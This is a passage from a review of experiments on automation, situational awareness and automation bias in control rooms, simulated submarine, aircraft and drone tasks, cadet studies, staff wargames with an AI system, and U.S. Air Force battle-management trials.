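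The crews used software that guided them through test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system. The researchers compared a manual version with three degrees of automation, using eight crews in each condition, and had a valve fail to close. Crews with more automation did not handle the fault significantly worse, and they scored higher on the researchers' measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

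Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism had developed over years. The slides for *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) are subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment" and list studies going back to 1997 from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. In a related exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers cannot predict how people will perform in a control room from results on simple tasks. They preferred to build general principles from research on complex settings.

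Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas in this experiment the valve failed and the software kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults could be expected to help with a faulty valve. The equivalent in air defence would be to test software that guides a crew through a radar breakdown, then draw conclusions about software that mistakes an airliner for a bomber.

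They also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important different readings were in the current state of the plant. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled the fault.

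The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues gave weight to these self-ratings. This is weaker support than the other objections, because self-ratings often follow people's confidence rather than their knowledge. The ratings do show that the professionals noticed, or believed they had noticed, something the other measures had not detected.

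The objection about the valve is strong, but the experiment is still relevant because many emergencies start outside the software, with broken equipment or an unexpected attack. If more automation leaves professional crews no worse at handling those emergencies, the damage may occur mainly when the automation itself fails or gives wrong information. That would narrow the empirical claim without refuting it.

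The reply also does not provide the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work, and they called the use of the model in real workplaces an open issue. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and one of these found no relationship between the degree of automation and any of the outcomes. The meta-analysis reported that participants' experience did not change the overall pattern, but three experiments are too few to settle that. In a conference paper on human-centred industry, Johnson (2025) was less cautious and still described the trade-offs as "clear" on the basis of the meta-analysis.

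### Steering by hand and watching machines steer

A ship simulator study gives more direct evidence that automation can reduce awareness even when nothing fails. For *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023), Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues asked sixteen students in Berlin to take a simulated 75-metre cargo vessel through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route by hand and let an autopilot navigate the other. Half had a light workload, with one simple signal to deal with between tests, while the other half had two to four signals, some of which required them to turn their view or remember a four-digit number.

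The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route and asked the students six questions about the ship's situation. The autopilot and a high workload each significantly reduced the students' scores. The effects added together, so awareness was lowest among busy students using the autopilot. They found no sign that the autopilot offset the high workload by giving students less to do.

Using the autopilot impaired projection most. Students using it were worse at giving the distance to the next turning point and the course change needed there, both of which a person must know to steer by hand but can ignore while an autopilot is working. The result fits the idea that people stop tracking information they no longer use, although it does not show that they would also overlook a danger. A question about how many other vessels were nearby came closer to showing this. Students using the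 autopilot did significantly worse on it, even though the chart display marked those vessels in bright red.

The autopilot did free some attention, as students answered a control question about buildings and other structures on the shore more accurately when they were not steering. They looked around more but learned less about what affected the ship's safety. Studies of drivers suggest a similar problem. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that when drivers of automated cars take up other tasks, they have less situational awareness than people driving manually.

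The experiment had only eight students in each workload group, so it cannot precisely estimate how much an autopilot reduces awareness. After the first freeze, the students also knew what the questions were, which Müller-Plath and colleagues thought would make the students' awareness unrealistically good. Nobody had to take over after a failure, so the experiment shows that the students lost knowledge but not that this harmed the voyage.

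Monitoring also differs by type of vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had eighteen people at Cranfield University in Britain watch simulations of a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the one being watched. They could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle, or from fourteen positions at three heights around the drone. Participants reported how many there were and where they came from, then rated their own awareness with the SART questionnaire.

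With screens alone, the average SART score for awareness was 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. The score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was. Compared with the ground vehicle, higher ratings of demand lowered the drone score by about 5.6 points and lower ratings of understanding lowered it by about 2.1, while higher ratings of attention raised it by about 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people finding the drone scene more demanding, rather than thinking they understood it less.

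Wang and colleagues also tested a vest that vibrated to indicate where a danger was coming from. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload did not rise significantly. Both results held even when the researchers turned the screens off. The vest may have made the dangers easier to locate, or it may have made people more confident. Participants' spoken reports could have helped decide between these explanations, but the published results give only the ratings. The study also had no condition in which people controlled the vehicles by hand, so it provides evidence about how to design monitoring stations but not about what people lose when they stop driving.

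### From the laboratory to combat

Failures were much more common in these experiments than users of a military system would normally expect. Kaber and Endsley's students lost the computer's help three times in ten minutes, and Le Blanc's participants had a pump fault about every ten minutes. People who expect a failure that soon are likely to watch for it. A crew whose system has worked for months may take much longer to notice a failure, so the experiments could understate the problem.

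They could also overstate it, because most participants were new to the task. In the Idaho experiment, the average time outside the limits after a pump fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of scored trials to 8.1 seconds on the fourth. Experienced military crews might recover better still. But the participants improved while facing repeated faults, and a crew with a reliable system would get that practice only if its commanders arranged exercises in which the system failed.

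Students can stand in for professionals in some research. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes experiments for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which suitably adjusted tasks placed comparable mental demands on students and expert operators. This supports using students to test whether a control panel overloads people. Students are less useful for studying comprehension, which depends on professional knowledge. An experienced air-defence operator may recognise an unusual flight path that would mean nothing to a student, but may also dismiss a real threat because it resembles many harmless flights.

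The kind of failure also matters. The 2014 meta-analysis's results on return to manual control come from cases in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task themselves. They don't cover what may be a harder military problem, in which software keeps running and displays a convincing but false picture. An operator needs a reason to doubt such a system before taking over from it.

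Experimenters also schedule failures at random or balance them across conditions to make a fair comparison. An enemy would try to cause a failure when the crew was busiest, which the ship experiment suggests is also when an automated system's users know least. Volunteers in a short trial are not tired from several days' fighting or afraid that a mistake will kill people on their own side.

Finally, missed boxes and seconds outside a limit cannot be converted into aircraft lost or bases hit. These measures let researchers compare two designs, but a commander deciding whether to leave a missile battery in automatic mode would need to know how often its crew could recover from a failure after months of reliable service, which none of these experiments measured.

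## Experiments with simulated submarine, aircraft and drone tasks

Some researchers have simulated particular military jobs, such as tracking ships from a submarine, releasing weapons from an aircraft or supervising several drones. The simulations are much simpler than the real jobs, and most participants were civilians. But participants do several tasks at once in each simulation, so researchers can see how automating one task affects the rest of their work.

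### Tracking ships from a simulated submarine

The crew of a submerged submarine locate other vessels mainly from the sounds those vessels make, and call each one they detect a contact. Track management means keeping track of each contact's identity, location and heading. Shayne Loft and his colleagues at the University of Western Australia simulated this job on a computer in a series of experiments. Participants followed the contacts' locations and headings to classify each contact and mark its closest point of approach, where it would pass nearest to the submarine. A real crew that got this wrong might mistake a warship for a merchant ship, or come up in front of a tanker.

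Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017) reported three experiments in *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*. Their software gathered and analysed information but made no decisions. They tested running it all the time, letting participants switch it on and off (adaptable automation), and having it switch on and off according to how busy the task was (adaptive automation).

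Compared with manual work, continuous automation improved performance and lowered workload. Adaptable automation also lowered workload, but improved performance only moderately. Adaptive automation neither improved performance nor lowered workload. All three reduced situational awareness.

The researchers also tested the prediction that automation would make people perform worse when they returned to manual control, but none of the three kinds made them significantly worse. However, every kind made participants worse at a task that they still did by hand and that required the same kind of information as the automated tasks. Automation can therefore harm a mission even if it never fails. For example, an air-defence operator might give worse warnings to friendly aircraft while the sorting software is working perfectly.

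In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues had students work with no automation, with software that only gathered and analysed information, or with software that also recommended decisions. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the automation unexpectedly or had it give wrong advice.

The information software improved performance moderately, but it reduced awareness and harmed performance on the task that people still did by hand. The recommending software improved performance more and lowered workload. It harmed the manual task no more than the information software did, and it caused no further loss of awareness. Students could return to manual control when they knew that either kind of software was no longer available. They also coped when the recommending software gave wrong advice. According to the lumberjack effect,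 the higher degree of automation should have reduced awareness and hindered recovery more, but it did not in this experiment.

The next experiment included full automation of a task. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022, first published online in 2021), Tatasciore and colleagues compared software that recommended actions, software that also carried them out, and no automation. Participants still had to decide for themselves when the submarine should dive. Late in the task, the software either recommended a wrong classification or made one itself.

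People who received recommendations did the automated tasks better and reported less workload, but did worse at the task they still performed by hand. When the software carried out the actions, it did the automated tasks perfectly until the failure, and people again reported less workload. Compared with people who had no automation, those using this software did no worse at the manual task, were no less aware of the situation, and did no worse when they returned to manual control. The two kinds of automation may differ because people have to read and check recommendations, which takes attention from other work, but can leave software alone when it acts by itself.

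When the software made its mistake, people whose software acted by itself were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. Immediately afterwards, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked without automation. They could do the task once they knew they had to, but some did not realise the software had failed.

An operator who knows the situation and has the skill to take over from a machine may still fail to notice that it has gone wrong, because noticing depends on watching the machine. Participants in the 2022 experiment stayed aware of the contacts but were less aware of what the software was doing with those contacts. In a submarine, the harm from a software error would last until somebody noticed it, and a single wrong classification could lead the crew to ignore a warship.

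The researchers made the automation fail only once, near the end, which is more realistic than repeated failures but gave them only one chance per participant to observe recovery from a failure. They could have missed a small difference in recovery, so the lack of a detected loss is evidence that any loss was modest, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Releasing a weapon

In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, P. A. Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, tested automating the decision to fire. Twelve pilots with an average of 1,183 flight hours each flew a single-seat simulator. They had to keep the aircraft on a path drawn on the display, correct warning lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

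The pilots did all three jobs themselves in the manual trials. With partial automation, the computer found the target and selected a weapon, but the pilot checked both and decided whether to fire. With full automation, the computer also fired. The pilots always flew the aircraft and watched the gauges themselves, so the experiment could measure how automating the attack affected their other work.

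Pilots responded to a gauge or light in 3.28 seconds on average with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. Hancock's explanation was that pilots could look away from the targets to check the gauges when nothing could be fired without their consent. When the computer could fire at any moment, he thought, they kept watching the centre of the display to see what it was doing. Response times in the manual trials did not differ significantly from those with either kind of automation.

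The paper reports that pilots tracked the path most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately by hand. But it gives the average tracking error as 1.19 in the manual trials and 1.37 in the automated ones, which would mean that pilots flew more accurately by hand. The paper's graph and discussion both match the stated order, which suggests a mistake in the printed averages, but the advantage of automation for flying remains uncertain.

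Hancock concluded from pilots' performance that they should keep control over the final release of weapons, but the data support this only modestly. If the stated tracking result is right, full automation produced the best flying, and a pilot close to the ground might reasonably prefer steadier flying to checking a gauge half a second sooner. Both differences between partial and full automation barely reached statistical significance. There may be better reasons for leaving the decision to fire to a person, but they would have to come from the consequences of a wrong shot or responsibility for it, which this experiment did not measure.

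He had also expected full automation to feel more demanding, because the pilots would be responsible for weapons they did not control, but their workload ratings did not differ between conditions. The manual trials lasted four minutes and the automated ones six, so the extra time may have hidden a benefit of automation.

Hancock checked whether the pilots were watching, though he did not test situational awareness. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. After the fully automated trial, he asked the pilots how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, and found only one case in which a pilot had missed the error. This looks better than the submarine result, but he had told the pilots beforehand that he would ask, and they had only six targets to remember. The comparison suggests that people can monitor a fully automated weapon for a few minutes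 if they have a definite reason to count what it does.

### Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants supervising several drones each managed fairly well with three but found the work more challenging with more than six. They had to check each drone's condition, study its sensor data and decide where to send it. This work grows in proportion to the number of drones, but the possible interactions between drones grow faster. Three drones form three pairs that might get in each other's way or search the same ground, while six form fifteen. The software reduced this complexity by grouping drones into teams, so a person could direct a team instead of each aircraft.

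Manual control may not be the best way to keep people informed when they have too much to control. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on teams of people and software agents, compared four levels of autonomy. Participants correctly identified a smaller share of targets under manual control than when the software acted with their consent (in the loop) or acted unless they vetoed it (on the loop).

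Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser studied this kind of overload for the U.S. Army in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009). In their simulation, one person supervised a drone and a ground robot on a five-minute reconnaissance mission. As the drone flew over possible targets, the participant had six seconds to zoom in on each one and label it as enemy or unknown. The robot stopped seven times, at places of interest or obstacles, and waited for an instruction. The participant also had to answer radio messages addressed to their call sign and ignore the rest.

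Meanwhile, symbols on the map sometimes jumped two squares without warning, as they would if an enemy unit had moved, and participants had to press a key when they noticed. The researchers used these responses to measure awareness, because a person who misses such changes has an outdated idea of where the enemy is.

They first ran the mission without automation. Sixteen young adults noticed only 35.2% of the changes that happened while they were busy with the drone. When the robot's status bar flashed at the same moment as the change, they noticed 13.3%. People often miss a visible change if something else draws their attention, which psychologists call change blindness. Controlling every task themselves therefore did not give these participants a good understanding of the battlefield.

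In the main experiment, another sixteen young adults flew twelve missions each. They had no help in some missions, while in others software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through. Under the adaptive arrangement, the software took over only if the participant had been noticing too few changes on the map.

| Measure | No automation | Software for everyone at half-time | Adaptive automation |
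|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation of either kind improved awareness and lowered workload. This is good evidence that automation can free attention for the wider situation, at least for badly overloaded people. The result appears to conflict with the submarine experiments, in which software that handled information reduced awareness. One difference is that the drone software relieved people of a frequent and urgent task. Another is that the map changes were separate from that task, whereas a submarine operator uses the same information about contacts for several purposes.

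The awareness questions required a yes or no, so a person who guessed every time would have got about half right. Participants without automation scored 29.7%, which suggests that they left many questions unanswered. Some of the improvement with automation may therefore have come from having time to reply rather than from knowing more. Responses to the map changes are better evidence, although a busy participant might also have noticed a change and not pressed the key.

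Parasuraman and colleagues do not describe any failure of the target software. Their experiment shows what people gain while such software works, but not whether participants would have noticed if it had labelled a friendly vehicle as an enemy. The submarine experiment with software that acted by itself suggests that some would have missed the error.

### How adaptive automation decides when to step in

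Fixed automation can help at the wrong times. For example, a flight computer may do most of the work during a quiet cruise, then need reprogramming in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. Designers of adaptive automation try to avoid this, so their systems need a way to detect when people need help.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes several kinds of trigger for adaptive automation. The simplest is an event. For example, an aircraft might activate all its defences when a particular threat appears. This works only for events the designers anticipated, and it doesn't take into account how well the pilot is coping. A system can instead measure the person's performance, or physical signs of workload such as pupil size and heart rate. It can also use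 a model that predicts when people will be overloaded, or combine several methods.

In the drone experiment, automation depended on the participant's performance. After four map changes, about two and a half minutes into the mission, the software checked whether the participant had noticed at least half of them. If not, it took over target identification for the rest of the mission. The software made this check only once and did not hand the task back if the participant improved.

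Four changes are too few to judge precisely how well someone notices them. A person who notices half of all changes in the long run will notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time. The designers could wait for more evidence, but that would delay help for a person who needs it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo accepted that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which may be too slow for a real mission. Physical signs change faster, but nobody had yet shown that soldiers could rely on such measurements in rough conditions.

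Parasuraman and colleagues reported that adaptive automation worked better than giving everyone the software halfway through. Participants noticed more changes and felt less workload, but their answers to the awareness questions did not differ significantly. The improvement from 42.9% to 57.8% is a relative gain of about 35%, though the paper gives it as 54% in one place and 34% in another.

The adaptive rule probably did not cause this improvement. Sixteen participants each flew four adaptive missions, and the software stayed off in only four of these 64 missions. In the other 60, it came on at half-time, as it did under the fixed arrangement. The results were the same when the researchers left out the participants who had not received the software. Participants therefore did better in the adaptive missions even when they received the same help at the same moment as in the fixed ones. Better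 timing cannot explain this, but chance or a difference in what participants expected might.

The researchers also argued that adaptive automation brought weaker participants up to the level of stronger ones. In the easier missions, thirteen people who received help then noticed about as many changes as three who had done well enough to go without it. But the three had qualified based on only a handful of changes, and people selected for unusually good scores tend to do less well the next time. The gap would probably have narrowed somewhat even if nobody had received help.

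Other results are mixed. In an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues (1997), which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, military air traffic controllers used software that advised them on aircraft descents. Their pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the software appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. In the submarine experiments, however, automation triggered by a busy period improved neither performance nor workload, and it reduced awareness. Switching automation on and off may itself take effort, because a person has to keep track of who is doing what. The case for adaptive automation therefore depends on the task and the trigger, and is weaker than the drone results suggest.

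Designers also have to decide whether the person or the system chooses what to automate and when. A system that makes this choice may surprise its users and leave them less sure of what is happening, but leaving it to users adds to their workload when they most need help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that early adaptive systems leave authority with the operator. The system could ask permission, or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. They made an exception for protecting the crew, where some responses could begin without permission.

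*The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a set of computer tasks for studying multitasking, which includes a version of the first approach. When a person's score on one task falls below a threshold, a light flashes to suggest switching on automation for that task, and the person decides whether to do so. Researchers can also make this automation unreliable to test what happens when people accept help that turns out to be poor.

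An air defence battery that switches to automatic control when operators are busy will do so as a raid develops, so the operators will be least involved when the situation is changing fastest. A better trigger might be an estimate of how well an operator could resume the task, which is the subject of *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Current performance is an incomplete guide to this, because people can perform well with a machine's help and still be unready to work without it.

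### Automating information more than decisions

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also proposed that machines could do nearly all the work of gathering and analysing information. Where lives are at stake, they advised giving machines only a moderate part in decisions unless the machines are perfectly reliable. By moderate, they meant that people should take part in the steps leading to a decision and make the final choice.

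Their strongest evidence came from an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007). Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. The other versions recommended a decision by ranking every pairing, showing the best three, or naming the best one. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

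When the software that recommended decisions was right, it improved accuracy more than the list of facts did and made people faster. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of recommendation but not with the list. The drop was larger with the more reliable software, probably because people had less reason to doubt it. In an earlier air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) likewise found that imperfect software did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target.

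These results justify caution about recommendations, but not a demand for perfect reliability. Suppose a recommendation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right. If it is right 80% of the time, it is worth having unless it lowers accuracy by more than 40 points when it is wrong. At 99% reliability, no possible drop would outweigh the gain. But if following wrong advice does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, because it can mean firing on friendly troops, a 20-point drop cancels the benefit even at 99%. The acceptable degree of automation therefore depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, and for some military decisions the harm may be small.

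The submarine experiments conflict with both halves of the advice. Software that only handled information still reduced awareness and harmed related work, so a high degree of automation at that stage has drawbacks. In the 2020 experiment, software that recommended decisions helped more and did no further harm. In the 2022 experiment, participants were worse at noticing a failure when the machine carried out actions than when it only recommended them. The 2014 meta-analysis found the greatest danger at an earlier point, between analysing information and choosing an action. Together, the studies do not support a single boundary that designers could apply to every system.

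Giving a person the final choice does not protect against bad information either. Rovira's participants could reject a poor recommendation because they could weigh the facts themselves. An operator cannot do this if an air-defence system labels an airliner as a bomber and shows only the label. Automated analysis is safest when people can still see the evidence behind it.

Software can also improve the flow of information without doing the analysis for people. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) compared two designs for a simulated submarine control room. In one, each operator's findings stayed on that operator's console, as they do in many existing submarines. For example, the sonar display showed a contact's bearing, but the display for working out its course did not. The other design shared relevant information between consoles,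 and the teams using it had better awareness. The operators still did the analysis themselves but had more information, which may be why this help did not have the drawback that Loft's group found with automated analysis.

Showing the reasoning behind recommendations is another way to reduce their risk. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), software recommended which of several uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission, and participants accepted or rejected its advice. When they could see more of its reasoning, they judged the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster. Telling them how confident the software was in each recommendation brought no overall improvement. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied whether operators should choose how much of the reasoning to see.

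The result supports keeping some useful recommendations that a strict reading of the 2007 advice would rule out. But explanations can make people more likely to agree with a machine, even when it is wrong. They also help only if the machine waits for a person to respond before acting. If it acts on its own, as in the 2022 submarine experiment, a person has to notice the mistake before an explanation can help.

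A word such as "moderate" is hard to apply to systems like the missile defence system THAAD. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described it in 2007 as having fairly high automation in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, while a person controlled the launch. That person made the final choice, as the three researchers advised, but may have had little part in the earlier steps.

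## Experiments with military personnel who receive advice from AI

A THAAD operator who approves a launch is acting on advice from a decision-support system. This type of software analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects.

People can misuse AI advice in two ways. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing something the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Most studies of both errors used civilians, so it was unclear whether military training makes them more or less likely.

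### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail.

After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft. The first five were easier, and the pictures always showed enough to work out the answer. After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation and could change the answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right only about half the time, regardless of the description.

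The experiment repeated one that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024 as *Bending the automation bias curve*. They found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's questions about AI correctly, so the study provided little evidence about people with real expertise. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

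| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials in which the advice was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

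Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference was statistically significant, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 cases. It remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI.

The results on correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count every failure to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people discounted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. These failures make up 44.4% of all trials, but the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so they make up nearly 90% of those with correct advice. The count therefore seems to include the many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from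 confidence in one's first answer. The measure is weak evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, or that either group is averse at all.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Neither factor affected the public's responses. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally deserves more confidence. In this experiment, however, the tested adviser was wrong just as often. Relying on a system's test record protects officers only to the extent that the tests were conducted honestly and are relevant to the battle they are fighting.

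### Why the cadets did better

The public's practice score of 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who cannot identify an aircraft has good reason to take advice, even from an adviser of unknown quality. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task, rather than because they understood AI better. The adjustment for practice scores makes this explanation less likely, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

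The two surveys also took place three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task did not depend on knowledge of technology. They accept, however, that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' stronger background in AI. The cadets all attended an American military academy, whereas the public respondents came from nine countries. Just under half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested or more careful than the rest.

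The design also gave all participants some protection against automation bias, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas many real systems present the recommendation first. The experiment did not measure situational awareness, and it could not detect errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. It shows how often cadets abandoned their initial judgement of a single picture in favour of an AI's advice, which is only a small part of an air-defence operator's work during a raid.

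### Officers' trust and what it predicts

Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) used a conjoint experiment to study how far members of the U.S. military would trust AI. In this method, people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out which features affect their answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow found that military participants trusted AI in theory but had conservative views on how forces should use and oversee it.

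The West Point cadets had similarly mixed views. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing.

Military personnel who express caution in a questionnaire may not act cautiously on duty. An officer may sincerely favour close oversight and still approve the fortieth recommendation of the night without reading it. Personnel can also begin to distrust an AI only when they are in real danger. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

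### Staff wargames with a chatbot

Military staff exercises are more realistic than a survey about aircraft pictures, because staffs usually work in groups and for hours at a time. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which Army officers could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that was then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

In a wargame at the Army War College about operations in the Pacific, the organisers initially discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, an AI system, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. About thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan was flawed, but one still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team delayed the necessary changes and nearly lost the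 game.

This is a case of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they receive. The officers had found the error but were slow to act on it because a plan already existed and seemed to carry some authority. A badly written plan from a senior colleague might have had the same effect. No second team played the game without AI, so it is unclear how much of the delay the software caused.

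In the other exercise, trainee strategists had to recommend U.S. policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead instructor considered a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about truly new situations because it works from patterns in past data. One omission by one model is far too little evidence for that, especially since the students made the same omission. It is more convincing to conclude that a staff using software to find what it has overlooked should not assume its analysis is complete just because the software finds no gaps.

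The same students ended up with a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first proposed, so they did not simply adopt its advice. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It shows that trained officers can anchor on a flawed machine plan even in a game designed to make them think, but not how often they do.

### Training as a remedy

Governments already rely on training to control automation bias. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest this helped the cadets resist wrong advice.

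Their study did not test that suggestion. Nobody randomly assigned people to attend West Point, and the academy selects its students as well as training them. If knowledge of AI were the cause, participants who had more of it should also have made fewer errors, but in the statistical model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Practice in making decisions under pressure or a habit of carefully checking an aircraft's features could explain the difference.

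The content of the training probably matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the best protection comes from measures that make people question a machine's output and verify it independently. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think through a problem before asking the AI about it, and that they make models fail in training so officers see how this happens. In the Pacific wargame, the team had to start without Donovan and still anchored on the AI's plan, which suggests that delaying the use of AI is not enough.

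Crews may also forget what they learned about the system's failures if it then works well for months. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, which agrees with Parasuraman's experiment on gauges. Commanders could plant occasional false recommendations during routine exercises and measure how many the crew catches. This would help the crew stay in the habit of checking and show whether the original training had worked.

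However, training cannot give operators the time or data to verify a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues also point out that a force's procedures may require its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault, and more training for operators would not correct the problem.

### The Air Force's battle-management trials

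The evidence most favourable to automation comes from the U.S. Air Force. In 2025 it began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these trials, software companies spend two weeks building tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools help produce courses of action, which are alternative plans for achieving a commander's aim.

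The first trial took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). The Air Force claimed that the tools made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. It released more detail about the next two:

| Trial | People working without AI | Software | Quality |
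|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: choosing weapons for targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on a par with people, though some plans would not have worked |
| September 2025: planning operations in several domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of people's |

The July speed figures come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The outlet divided plans by time and calculated that the software was 400 times faster. Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, put the gain at 16 times. The two men may have been measuring different things. Only choosing a plan that will work helps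 a commander, and that takes much longer than producing a list of plans.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people, but General Claude warned that some of its plans were not completely viable. He told The War Zone that a plan might, for example, assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target hidden by cloud. Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. But errors of this kind are hard to spot, because a reviewer needs to know about both the weapon and the weather.

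Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to look through the solutions to a single problem. In practice, people would read only the solutions that the software ranked highest, so the software would do most of the selecting before people made the final choice.

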